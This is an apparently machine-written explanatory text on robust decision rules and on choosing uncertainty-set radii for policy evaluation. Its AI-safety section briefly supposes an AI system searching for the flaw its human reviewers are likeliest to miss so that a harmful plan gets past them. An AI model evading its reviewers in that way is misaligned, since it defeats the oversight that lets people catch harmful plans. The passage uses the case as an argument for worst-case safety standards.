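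The difficulty is choosing the first weights. Equal weights seem neutral but depend on how the evaluator lists the possibilities. If A's rate could be either 0.9 or 0.75, equal weights give an average of 0.825. If the evaluator then splits the lower case into three, for example by the cause of the drop, and weights all four cases equally, A's average falls to 0.788 and B ranks first. Splitting a case this way does not affect maximin, because A's lowest rate is still 0.75.

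### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, in 1951. The evaluator calculates each policy's regret under each distribution and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If A's rate may be 0.9 or 0.75, A's largest regret is 0.05, at the lower rate, and B's is 0.10, at A's higher rate. Minimax regret therefore picks A, while maximin picks B because B's rate of 0.8 is above A's lower rate of 0.75. If A's lower rate is 0.5 instead, A's largest regret is 0.30 and both rules pick B.

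Regret excludes losses that no choice could have avoided. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* illustrates this with a company that places one hub among its customers. The best location is the customers' average location, and the extra cost of any other location is its squared distance from that average. If a shift can move the average by at most r, a hub at the predicted average has a regret of at most r², even when customers could be so far away that the worst-case cost has no limit. Similarly, a hospital where every policy does equally badly can determine every policy's robust value but adds nothing to any policy's regret.

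*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) argues that if every distribution in the set could plausibly be the true one, it makes sense to keep regret low under all of them. In its newsvendor example, the strategy that minimizes regret has a somewhat lower worst-case profit than the maximin strategy, but it reduces regret by much more than it reduces that profit.

Maximin can also ignore data. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, cite earlier findings that the rule gives trivial recommendations about treatments. Suppose a new treatment might help or harm, and a planner must decide in advance how to act on the results of a noisy trial. Any plan that sometimes adopts the treatment has a negative expected benefit if the treatment is harmful, while never adopting it guarantees zero. Maximin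 therefore recommends never adopting it, whatever the trial finds. Minimax regret uses the trial results, because never adopting a treatment that works leads to large regret.

Under minimax regret, the best choice may also be to randomize. If the evidence puts a treatment's benefit between −0.03 and 0.07, the maximin choice is to treat nobody. Treating a random 70% of patients limits the maximum regret to 0.021, compared with 0.03 for treating everyone and 0.07 for treating no one. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that randomized rules are often optimal, and sometimes the only optimal ones, when even unlimited data would not show whether a treatment helps.

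Minimizing the maximum regret may sacrifice protection against bad outcomes to pursue gains. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* warns that the choice with the least regret can do worse in the worst case than a choice that ignores uncertainty altogether. Suppose one policy earns 0.80 under the nominal distribution, 0.60 under a bad one and 0.80 under a good one, and another earns 0.78, 0.50 and 1.00. The second has the smaller maximum regret (0.10 against 0.20), although it earns less under both the nominal and the bad distribution.

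The other is that the ranking of two policies can depend on a third. If A's rate is 0.9 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, adding a policy D that earns 0.1 in the first and 0.95 in the second raises A's largest regret to 0.20 and B's to 0.15. B now ranks first, although D has a regret of 0.80 and would never be chosen. Ellsberg notes that minimax regret violates Savage's requirement of a complete, consistent ordering. An evaluator who publishes scores would have to revise them whenever a new policy appeared.

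### Why worst-case regret may not vanish with more data

Blanchet and colleagues considered worst-case regret in their work on learning policies but did not use it, because it need not approach zero as the data grow. Worst-case regret compares a policy with the best one for the new distribution, which data from the nominal distribution cannot identify. In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.75, even an evaluator who knows P0 exactly cannot get the largest regret below 0.033, which is achieved by choosing A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise. Blanchet and colleagues instead measure how far a policy's robust value falls short of the best robust value available. Under their method, this shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of data points.

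This is a good reason to choose a target that a learning algorithm can reach, but it matters less when ranking finished policies. The remaining 0.033 comes from not knowing the new place. *Beyond IID* (2022) studies how this remainder, the worst-case regret with unlimited data, grows with the radius.

Regret behaves differently when the data come from where the policy operates. In *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026), the drift is fixed, but the controller knows only the range it lies in. The drift closest to zero gives the worst-case value. The smallest achievable worst-case regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of periods, so regret per period goes to zero as the controller learns.

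### Mixing the best estimate with the worst case

Ellsberg doubted that anyone should use maximin alone, since it ignores all the evidence about which distributions are likelier. He proposed ranking by

ρ × (value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest value in the set),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the estimate. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary expected value, and at ρ = 0 it is maximin.

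His subjects' choices support a mixture. Many still prefer the known urn when only 49% of its balls are red, but they eventually switch as that share falls further. Strict maximin over every possible proportion would favor the known urn even if it held only one red ball.

Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?", since the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. He replies that the estimate may rest on very little evidence. The mixed rule favors options whose value depends less on the estimate, and it gives up little if the estimate is right. He also admits that the rule favors familiar practices, whose risks people know, over innovations. An evaluator who uses it would therefore give a policy with a long record an advantage over a new one with the same estimated value.

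The mixed rule is a form of maximin. Replacing each distribution P in the set with the mixture ρP0 + (1 − ρ)P, where P0 is the best estimate, gives a smaller set. The lowest expected value over this set equals Ellsberg's score, so the rule satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms with the smaller set. If A's rate can fall from 0.9 to 0.7 in the original set and ρ is 0.5, then in the smaller set it can fall only to 0.8, the rate at which A ties with B.

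| Rule | A's rate is 0.9 or 0.75 | A's rate is 0.9 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B | B |
| Minimax regret | A | B |
| Averaging | A, unless the lower rate has weight above 2/3 | A, unless the lower rate has weight above 1/4 |
| Ellsberg's mixture, with 0.9 as the estimate | A, if ρ is above 1/3 | A, if ρ is above 3/4 |

### One unlikely distribution can decide the ranking

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it would use maximin, and so would favor the worst-off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a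 flight, and because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

This example mostly doesn't count against the robust value, which averages over outcomes before taking a minimum. If the good job in Chicago has a reward of 1, the dull job 0.5 and death −1,000, the Chicago job's robust value is about 0.99 even when the set allows a crash risk of up to 1 in 100,000.

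The same objection applies when maximin ranks models by their worst distribution instead of their worst outcome. Suppose the evaluator thinks A's rate in the new place has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 0.5 and is otherwise 0.9. A's average is 0.8996, but maximin still picks B, which gives up almost 0.1 per decision on average.

Defenders can reply that an evaluator who knows the chance is 1 in 1,000 should use it, since Wald meant his rule for cases where no such number is available. Rawls thought maximin unsuitable in general. He defended it where probabilities are very uncertain, the guaranteed minimum is satisfactory, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. For A and B, the second condition may hold, since B guarantees 0.8. The third depends on what a failure means, since a lost sale is more tolerable than a death. Harsanyi argued that people can always assign probabilities,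 even if only equal ones. Most evaluators have partial knowledge of the probabilities. They often know that a distribution is unlikely without knowing whether its chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, and in the 0.9 or 0.5 case A has the higher expected reward at either chance.

### Information inside the set

Maximin uses evidence only to decide which distributions belong to the set, so evidence that some members are likelier than others does not affect the ranking. One remedy is to use data to shrink the set, although *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2024) shows that this can make decisions worse.

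In Cheng's example, Netflix can recommend a film aggressively or mildly. An aggressive recommendation earns 2 from a user who likes the film and −1 from one who doesn't, while a mild one earns 0.5 and 0. Either every user has a 1/3 probability of liking the film, or each user's probability is 3/5 or 1 and may differ from other users'. The worst case is 1/3, where the aggressive recommendation earns 0 on average and the mild one earns 1/6, so maximin picks the mild one.

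Suppose the true probability that a user likes the film is 1/3, and a third of the users in a large sample like it. A common method keeps only the explanations that make the data most probable. For every three users, the true explanation gives the observed pattern a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. Under a rival explanation, the user who liked the film was certain to like it and the other two each had a 3/5 probability of liking it, which gives the pattern a probability of 1 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 0.16. The method therefore discards the true explanation, and the worst case becomes 3/5. Netflix then switches to the aggressive approach, and its average earnings fall from 1/6 to 0.

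Cheng's alternative keeps every explanation whose average probability is close to the observed frequency. With enough data, it almost surely keeps the true one, and in this example it leads to the right choice in every case. Cheng also proves that unless the data identify the true process, no method can guarantee that shrinking the set is harmless in every decision problem. The extra information is useful, but an evaluator who uses it carelessly can lose the coverage that justified the robust value.

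### Where the set ends

The maximin ranking of A and B reverses when the lowest success rate in the set crosses 0.8. The other rules have thresholds too, but maximin is more sensitive because a single added distribution can determine the whole score. If A's lowest rate is 0.85, adding a distribution with a rate of 0.5 lowers A's score by 0.35, even if the evaluator doubts that it belongs in the set. Under averaging, a new distribution with a weight of 1% changes A's score by less than 0.01. Under Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 0.75, the change is about 0.09. A maximin evaluator therefore has to justify the boundary of the set more carefully than anything inside it, and methods for estimating that boundary from data have errors.

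### Worst-case standards in AI safety

Researchers who work on preventing harm from advanced AI argue for worst-case standards because one failure of a sufficiently powerful system could cause irreversible damage. In their view, a good average on the training distribution is not enough for such a system. It must also avoid catastrophe on unfamiliar inputs, and even a small probability of catastrophic failure is unacceptable. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 decisions succeeds 99.999% of the time, but it is almost certain to fail at least once in a million decisions.

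If an evaluator scores models by average reward and gives catastrophe a huge negative reward, the score depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is very hard to measure. With a catastrophe counted as −10 million, a rate of 1 in a billion lowers the average by 0.01, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 lowers it by 100. Running 100,000 tests without a catastrophe can't distinguish these rates with any confidence, and it provides little evidence about inputs unlike those in the tests.

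Unlike the robust value, this standard covers every input, not just every distribution in a limited set, and it concerns only catastrophic failures. A system may give a useless answer to a strange question as long as it doesn't do something actively harmful. Ignoring lesser failures makes the standard easier to meet, and evaluators can still rank the systems that pass by average reward.

Showing that a system passes a worst-case test is hard. Developers can search for inputs that cause disaster and retrain the system on them, try to prove that no such inputs exist, or examine the system's internal workings. If finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching would find about 24 failures, and deployment on a thousand times as many inputs would expose about ten more. Proofs need an exact definition of catastrophe, which nobody has. Skeptics doubt that developers could ever have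 a strong argument that no failures remain.

AI safety researchers also use worst-case assumptions for reasons that have little to do with guarantees, and a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguishes several:

- An adversary may be searching for weaknesses. An AI system that wants to get a harmful plan past its human reviewers would look for the flaw they are likeliest to miss, so the rarity of such flaws is little comfort.
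- Most of the possible results may be bad, even though nobody is selecting for bad ones. This is a claim about probability. If half of the systems that training could produce were safe, the chance of a safe one would be about half.
- A solution that works under harsh assumptions also works under mild ones. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a method that is secure in that case is secure in general.
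- Extra work may matter most in moderately bad situations. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, a little progress helps about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.
- Many unlikely problems can add up. With 100 independent problems, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 63%.
- People tend to be too optimistic when they plan.

The possibility of an adversary is the only direct reason to rank by the minimum, because an adversary tries to bring about the worst case. The arguments about bad results, many small problems and optimism are reasons to use better probabilities, which can be included in an average. The other two arguments are about which problems to work on rather than how to score a finished system.

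Some participants object that in machine learning a fully worst-case assumption usually makes a problem impossible to solve. If future data could follow any pattern, no method can guarantee accurate predictions. One reply is that a method may still achieve low regret, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best available predictor, even when every predictor does badly.

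## Estimating the robust value and choosing the size of the set

An evaluator who wants to report a policy's robust value usually has records of decisions that a different policy made, and must estimate from them what the new policy would have earned. The evaluator also has to choose the radius, which the formulas take as given. More data solve the estimation problem but do not determine the right radius if the policy may run somewhere different from where the data were collected.

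### Scoring a policy from another policy's records

A record holds a situation, an action and the reward that followed, but not the rewards that other actions would have earned. Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 customers, half new and half returning, and an evaluator wants to score a new policy that recommends one product to each customer. The shop's old policy, called the logging policy, recommended products partly at random. It picked the same product as the new policy for 80% of new customers and 20% of returning ones. That leaves 400 matching records of new customers, all successes, and 100 of returning customers, 80 of them successes.

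The success rate in the matching records is 480 out of 500, or 96%. This is too high, because returning customers are harder to please and make up only a fifth of the matching records instead of half. The evaluator corrects this by weighting each matching record by one divided by the probability that the logging policy would choose that action. Each new customer then counts as 1.25 and each returning customer as 5, while records that do not match count as zero. The weighted successes are 400 × 1.25 + 80 × 5 = 900 and the weighted failures are 20 × 5 = 100. The estimated success rate is therefore 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, so this policy has the same rewards as policy A.

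Blanchet and colleagues put the same weights into the KL dual, which needs the average of exp(−reward/α) under P0. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a starting value for α.
2. Multiply each record's weight by exp(−reward/α), add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Call this average W.
3. Find the slope and the curvature of −α log W − αδ as α changes.
4. Subtract slope/curvature from α (a Newton step), and return to step 2 until α stops changing.
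5. Report −α log W − αδ as the robust value.

With the shop's records and a radius of 0.044, α goes from a starting value of 1 to 1.163, then 1.226, then 1.233, which is the best α. At that α, W is 0.5 and the estimated robust value is 0.8, the exact answer for policy A. Without the weights, the estimate would have been 0.89.

Dividing by the sum of the weights rather than the number of records matters more here than for an ordinary average. The weights average 1 in the long run, but in one sample they might average 0.95. Dividing by the number of records then makes W 5% too low, which adds 0.051α to the expression. The penalty for the radius subtracts only 0.044α, so the expression grows without limit as α increases, and the estimated guarantee is infinite. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* warns of this breakdown. The position of the weights also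 matters. Blanchet and colleagues point out that a rival estimator, which multiplies the reward by its weight inside the exponential, does not converge to the robust value as the number of records grows.

For a policy fixed in advance, they prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, and is approximately normal in large samples. When the best α is positive, its variance is σ²/n, with

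σ² = (α²/W²) × E[(exp(−reward/α) − W)² / π0],

where π0 is the logging policy's probability of choosing the new policy's action. In the shop, σ is about 0.90, so the standard error is 0.028. If the new policy had made all 1,000 decisions itself, the standard error would be 0.013. The difference comes mostly from the returning customers, each of whom stands in for five, and in particular from the 20 recorded failures. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.86, so the evaluator cannot say whether A ranks above B at this radius. Halving the error takes four times as many records.

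The result requires that the evaluator know the logging policy's probabilities and that the policy tried every action in every kind of situation with at least some minimum probability. The policy's choices must also have depended only on the recorded information. Hospital records can easily violate this last condition. If doctors start a drug early for patients who look ill in ways the chart leaves out, the weighted average misrepresents P0, and more records of the same kind do not correct the error.

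### When the logging probabilities are unknown

Records of human decisions seldom include the probability of each decision, so evaluators have to estimate it. Estimates from a flexible machine-learning model may converge more slowly than 1/√n, and their error then carries over into the simple weighted estimate. Even when the probabilities are known, the weighted estimate does not have the lowest possible variance.

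The usual remedy for an ordinary average is the doubly robust approach, which predicts the reward of every action and uses the weighted records only to correct the predictions. This approach is harder to apply to a robust value because the quantity to predict is exp(−reward/α), which changes with α, and the best α is unknown. An evaluator might need a separate prediction model for every possible α.

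*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* avoids this by fitting models at a single rough guess of α. The method divides the records into several parts and, for each part, uses the others to estimate the logging probabilities and a first value of α. It fits two models at that α, one for exp(−reward/α) and one for reward × exp(−reward/α). It then applies all the models to the part it left out, combines the parts and solves one equation for the final α. The second model is included so that small mistakes in any of the fitted models largely cancel.

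The error of the final estimate still shrinks as 1/√n, roughly as long as the product of the errors in the logging probabilities and the reward models shrinks faster than that. With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01, so two models with errors somewhat below 0.1 would be good enough. The estimate also has the lowest possible variance in large samples. In the shop, this would lower the standard error only from 0.0285 to 0.0277, because most of the noise comes from how rarely the old policy made the right recommendation to returning customers. Evaluators who do not know the logging probabilities benefit more.

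### A radius for sampling error

Some evaluators use a radius only to account for the finite sample, not for a move to a new place. They center the set on the observed data and use the robust value as a cautious estimate of the policy's average under P0. The radius they need depends on whether the set must contain P0 or only give a valid bound on one average. Gotoh and colleagues list both aims among those that researchers use to set radii.

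Suppose the evaluator has n = 1,000 independent records of the policy's own decisions, each in one of 50 categories. In large samples, 2n times the KL divergence between the observed and true distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 49 degrees of freedom. It is below 66.3 in about 95% of samples, so a set that contains P0 with 95% probability needs a radius of about 66.3/2,000, or 0.033.

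A bound on one policy's average needs much less. By the small-radius approximation, a radius of δ lowers the robust value by about √(2δ × variance). An ordinary lower confidence limit is 1.96 standard errors below the sample mean, which is 1.96 × √(variance/n). The two are equal when

δ = 1.96²/(2n),

or about 0.0019 for 1,000 records. The variance cancels, so the same radius works for any single policy. The resulting limit is below the true average in about 97.5% of samples.

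If A succeeds in exactly 90% of the 1,000 records, its robust value is 0.881 at the small radius and 0.815 at the large one. The small set almost never contains P0, since the typical divergence between the sample and the truth is about 0.025. It still works because it only has to contain some distribution under which the policy earns no more than under P0. If rewards can take any value in a range, the KL divergence between P0 and any finite sample is infinite, so no KL set around the sample contains P0. The bound on the average still holds in large samples.

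Both radii shrink in proportion to 1/n, so with 10,000 records they fall to 0.0033 and 0.00019. The smaller radius applies only to a policy chosen before the evaluator looks at the data. To give valid limits for 20 policies at once, a simple correction replaces 1.96 with about 3.02, which raises the radius for 1,000 records to 0.0046.

### Why old data cannot set the radius for a shift

Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time in the old place. Its success rate in the new place might also be 90%, or it might be 70%. The old records are the same in both cases, so any rule that calculates a radius from those records alone must give the same radius for both. But the first case involves no shift, while the second requires a radius of at least 0.154. With unlimited data, a radius for sampling error would shrink to zero in both cases.

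Cross-validation has the same limitation. The evaluator sets aside some of the old records, tries several radii on the rest and keeps the radius that does best on the records set aside. This can reduce errors from a small sample, but the records set aside also come from P0, so they contain no evidence about how another place might differ. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* (Balter and Pelsser, 2015) argues more generally that nobody can make a decision robust using past events alone.

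An evaluator who faces both problems needs an allowance for each. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add the two allowances. If the sample is within Wasserstein distance r of P0, and P0 is within η of the true test distribution, then the sample is within r + η of the test distribution. The data can help set r but not η, which someone has to supply.

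KL radii do not add up in this way. Lowering A's success rate from 0.9 to 0.8 takes a divergence of 0.044, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 takes 0.028, but going directly from 0.9 to 0.7 takes 0.154, more than twice their sum. With a KL set, it is safer to choose a radius for the shift alone and then put a confidence interval around the estimated robust value. For A at a radius of 0.044, this means reporting both the estimate of 0.8 and the lower end of the interval, about 0.74.

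### Distances between past environments

If the evaluator has records from several places, the differences between them suggest how much the next place might differ. Blanchet and colleagues used this approach with voters in different cities. They picked a random 20% of the cities, estimated the KL divergence of those voters from the voters in the other cities, and repeated the process 100 times. Each estimate added the divergence in the voters' recorded traits to the divergence in how voters with the same traits responded. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2, so 0.2 is a candidate radius.

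The method assumes that the next city differs from the old ones in the same way, and to about the same degree, as the old ones differ from each other. Pooling cities also hides some of the variation between them. The divergence of a pooled group from the rest is never more than the average divergence of its members, weighted by their number of voters, so a radius based on groups may be too small for a single unusual city. If the policy will be used in one city at a time, it would be better to measure the divergence of each city separately.

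The estimates also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the data. Blanchet and colleagues grouped voters' birth years, since a year that appeared in one set of cities but not in the other would make the divergence infinite. Broader groups give smaller divergences, while estimates from finer groups are noisier and can make identical places look different. With 50 categories and 1,000 records from each of two identical places, the estimated divergence averages about 0.049, which is more than the radius at which A and B tie.

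### A budget or a statistical test

A firm with no data from other places can choose the radius by deciding how large a drop in the best available robust value it will accept. Blanchet and colleagues compare this drop to an insurance premium and suggest setting a budget for it, then taking the largest radius that stays within the budget. If A and B are the only policies and the budget is 0.05, the radius is about 0.012, where A's robust value is 0.85. A still ranks first there, so the firm makes the same choice as if it had ignored the shift. With a budget of 0.1, there is no largest radius, because the best robust value never falls below B's 0.8.

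The budget describes the firm's attitude to risk and contains no information about the new market, so it gives no reason to believe that the set covers that market. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe choosing the radius as "more a managerial decision" than a scientific one.

Balter and Pelsser instead choose the set by asking which changes to the model would be hard to detect. Their models describe quantities that move randomly over time, such as the price of an investment. They imagine a future statistician who uses T years of data to test whether the original model is still right, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An alternative model belongs in the set if the test would detect it less than 80% of the time. For a constant change in drift, measured in units of the random noise, the set includes every change up to 2.48/√T, where 2.48 is the sum of the cutoffs for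 a 5% false-alarm rate (1.64) and a 20% miss rate (0.84). The same limit applies when the change varies over time, as long as it never exceeds the limit. The KL divergence over the whole period is then at most 3.08.

A radius of 3.08 for a single decision would lower A's guarantee to zero, but here the radius covers the whole period. If the period contains 100 independent decisions and every one shifts by the same amount, the divergences add up, so each can be at most about 0.031. A's robust value is then 0.818. With 1,000 decisions it is 0.876, because a longer test can detect smaller changes.

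This approach suits a slow change that might go unnoticed where a policy already runs. It is less suitable for moving the policy to a plainly different place. In the sepsis study, the difference in ventilator use between California and Pennsylvania has a KL divergence of about 0.35 per patient, so nine patients are enough to exceed 3.08. A set of hard-to-notice changes would therefore leave this difference out. The result also depends on the conventional error rates of 5% and 20%, and on the measure of distance. With χ² divergence, the same rates give a radius of about 468.

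### Data from the new place

A small sample from the target is the most direct evidence about a shift, but it may be too small to measure one. Suppose the evaluator knows P0 precisely and collects 100 records from a new place, again with 50 categories. If nothing has changed, the sample will still diverge from P0 by about 0.25 on average. Setting the radius to the measured divergence would then lower A's guarantee to about 0.63 even though there was no shift. The evaluator has to subtract the divergence expected by chance or use fewer categories.

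If the new records show how the policy itself performed, the evaluator can estimate its average reward directly, without a radius. In 100 trials, an observed success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is enough to show that A's average reward there is below B's 0.8. A radius is more useful when the new records describe only the people, or only the results of other actions.

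Records of people without their responses are often easy to collect. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that KL sets that cover every kind of shift are too conservative when such records are available. They assume that the mix of situations in the new place is known and that the reward for a given action in a given situation stays the same. Their method builds a cautious model of those rewards. Where the old data contain little information about situations and actions that will be common in the new place, the model's predictions move toward a default that the evaluator chose beforehand. Because the new mix is known, the method needs no radius for the shift in the mix, but it does not protect against changes in how people respond.

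For machines, engineers can record the target system and fit the set to its behavior. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with a simplified model of a system such as an industrial robot, then look for small sets of disturbances that let the model reproduce every measured movement. They also bound the probability that a new movement falls outside what the model allows. The bound applies to tests like the recorded ones, so a robot that begins to carry heavier loads needs new measurements. These sets contain individual behaviors, so they can be used to prove that a robot will not hit a wall, but they do not directly give a worst average reward.

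### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods use the errors of past predictions to set limits on the next error. Suppose an evaluator has 99 past errors and assumes the next error is exchangeable with them, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The next error then has at most a 5% chance of being among the five largest. This holds for any distribution of errors.

Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, use this idea to compare sizes of uncertainty set. Their sets contain outcomes, such as possible levels of demand, and the planner prepares for the worst outcome in the set. For each size they calculate how often the real outcome fell outside the set and how much extra the plan cost compared with the best plan in hindsight. They then adjust each average for the one case not yet seen. If B is the largest loss possible and n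 is the number of calibration cases, the adjusted figure is

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1).

For example, a set that missed 5 of 100 outcomes gets an adjusted miss rate of 5.9%. Averaged over possible calibration samples, the adjusted figure is at least the true expected loss. Plotting the robust value and the adjusted miss rate for every size shows how much value a planner would give up for more protection, which is more informative than using 95% out of habit. A size picked from the plot needs to be checked on fresh data, because the choice favors sizes whose miss rates happened to be low in the first sample.

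All of this assumes that future cases are exchangeable with past ones, which rules out a shift. The same reasoning could apply to a shift if whole environments were exchangeable. With 19 past markets, for example, the chance that the next one is farther from P0 than all of them would be at most 1 in 20. But few evaluators have that many, and a firm that has always expanded into similar countries cannot treat a very different one as exchangeable with them.

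### The conformal–Wasserstein comparison

Long and colleagues tested conformal and Wasserstein corrections with and without a shift. In one experiment, an image classifier had to give a list of labels that contained the right one at least 90% of the time. Each label's score was 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to it, and the list included every label with a score up to a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with 1,000 clean images and tested it on 49,000 blurred ones. Because a sample of 1,000 can by chance produce a threshold that is too low, they required only that the threshold reach 90% coverage in at least 90% of trials.

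A conformal correction moves the threshold to a higher-ranked score in the sample, while a Wasserstein correction adds a fixed amount to the threshold. Both methods in the comparison also allowed for a shift in which every score could move by 0.002 and 2% of scores could change by any amount. The table gives the results of 200 trials with the mildest motion blur.

| Method | Trials that reached 90% coverage | Median number of labels | Trials with a vacuous threshold |
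|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, no allowance for shift | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, with allowance | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, with allowance | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The Wasserstein method met its target, but in 34% of trials its threshold was above 1. No score can exceed 1, so in those trials the list contained all 1,000 labels, which made it correct but useless. Only 64% of trials had a threshold that was both valid and informative, well short of 90%. The researchers chose the Wasserstein radius for sampling error, 0.02, because it had worked in an earlier experiment. Their formula for a radius with a proven guarantee would give at least 0.039 if the scores span the whole range from 0 to 1, and the larger radius would push more thresholds above 1.

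The problem comes from adding a fixed amount to a score with an upper limit. In another experiment, the researchers predicted where cars would be in six seconds, setting the threshold on cars driving straight and testing it on cars that were turning. The score was the prediction error in meters, which has no upper limit. The Wasserstein method reached its target in 99.9% of trials, with an average radius of 33.1 meters, compared with 36.7 for the conformal method. These guarantees apply to a threshold that most individual scores stay below, not to an average. But a similar problem arises in evaluating a policy whose rewards cannot fall below zero, because too large an allowance gives a robust value of zero.

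Long and colleagues chose the allowance for shift so that a related conformal method would reach 90% average coverage on the mildly corrupted images, which required labeled examples of the shift. The same allowance was too small for severe corruption. They describe estimating the allowance from data, and accounting for the error in that estimate, as an open problem.

The driving data also show why it is hard to guess an allowance from a description of the shift. The 90th percentile of the prediction errors was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore (23.9 and 23.7 meters), but it rose from 20.2 meters for straight driving to 29.7 for turning.

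### Average reward against worst-case sensitivity

An evaluator who cannot defend any particular radius can fall back on the initial rate at which a policy's guarantee falls, which Gotoh and colleagues call its worst-case sensitivity. In terms of reward, it is the limit of

(expected value − robust value at δ) / g(δ)

as δ approaches zero. The function g adjusts for the type of set. It is √δ for KL and χ² sets, where the guarantee first falls with the square root of the radius, and δ for total variation sets. Without this adjustment, the rate for a KL set would be infinite.

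The sensitivity depends on the kind of shift the set allows. For KL and χ² sets, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, so policy A is three times as sensitive as policy C, which earns either 1 or 0.8. For total variation sets, it is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, which is 1 for A and 0.2 for C. B's sensitivity is zero in both cases.

Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting average performance against sensitivity. On this plot, the planner can rule out A, since C has the same average and is less sensitive. B and C both remain options, since C has a higher average but B is less sensitive. Robust training at different radii produces decisions close to the best available trade-offs, so the planner can choose a radius from the plot. A sensible choice is the radius beyond which giving up more average reward reduces sensitivity only a little. If even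 a small reduction requires giving up a lot of average reward, the planner may do better to change the system. In Gotoh and colleagues' inventory example, a contract that lets a shop return unsold goods makes its costs less sensitive to a wrong demand forecast.

Choosing a radius this way requires no estimate of the shift, but it provides no evidence that the radius is large enough to cover it. Sensitivity also describes only very small shifts, so policies with equal sensitivities can have very different guarantees at larger radii. Suppose policy E earns 0.8 in nine cases out of ten and 1.8 in the tenth. It has the same mean as A, 0.9, and the same standard deviation, 0.3, so their KL sensitivities are equal. Yet E's guarantee never falls below 0.8 at any KL radius, while A's falls to 0.743 at a radius of 0.1 and eventually to zero as the radius grows.

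### Reporting the whole curve

At a radius of 0.044, A and B have the same robust value, 0.8. Reporting only that number hides that A earns 0.1 more than B if nothing changes, and that A's robust value is 0.295 lower than B's at a radius of 0.5. Plotting each policy's robust value over a range of radii shows both differences. Each curve starts at the policy's ordinary expected value. Its initial rate of fall is the policy's sensitivity, and the radius at which it crosses an acceptable level is the policy's stability.

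The curve also makes it easier to choose a radius. To rank A and B by robust value, a firm needs to decide only whether the radius should be above or below 0.044. It does not need to choose between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, because B ranks first at both. Two hospitals with different expectations about their patients can use the same published curve, whereas with a single score both would have to accept the radius that the evaluator chose. The curve takes little extra work, because the evaluator can reuse the records and weights and solve for a new α at each radius.

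The horizontal axis can also be a limit on the best achievable reward, instead of a distance between distributions. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, considers a company that wants to recommend a new range of products to a local shop. The shop's best past range earned $21 per customer, and the company believes that the manager knows the customers well enough for this to be close to the most that any range could earn. Because the company cannot put an exact figure on that belief, Sturt plots the new range's worst-case revenue against every possible limit on what the best range could earn. A low limit rules out scenarios in which the manager missed a much better range, so it may raise the worst-case revenue. The company can then check how close to $21 the limit must be for the new range to be a safe improvement. If the belief is wrong, the worst case calculated without the limit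 still applies, provided that the original set contains the truth.

A curve over radii needs confidence intervals, which usually widen as the radius grows. With the shop's 1,000 records, the standard error for policy A is 0.021 at a radius of zero, 0.028 at a radius of 0.044 and 0.042 at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, failures make up about half of the worst distribution, but the evaluator has only 20 recorded failures to estimate them from.

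## Simulations in which the shift is known

In a simulation, investigators create both the old environment and the new one, so they can compare a policy's guaranteed reward with the reward it earns in the new environment. They can also try many shifts of the same size, which nobody can do with real hospitals or markets.

### Three actions and six sizes of shift

Blanchet and colleagues simulated situations, each made up of five numbers between −1 and 1, in which a policy chooses one of three actions. Each action's reward is normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the situation and a standard deviation of 0.8 for the first action, 0.2 for the second and 0.4 for the third. They used 2,500 cases to train an ordinary policy to maximize average reward and a robust policy to maximize the robust value over a KL set of radius 0.2. They repeated this 1,000 times with new data.

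For normal rewards, the expression −α log E[exp(−reward/α)] from the dual formula equals the mean reward minus a penalty of variance/(2α). The ideal robust policy therefore picks the action with the highest penalized mean in each situation. If α were 1, the penalty would be 0.32 for the first action and 0.02 for the second. The robust policies in the simulation did favor the second action.

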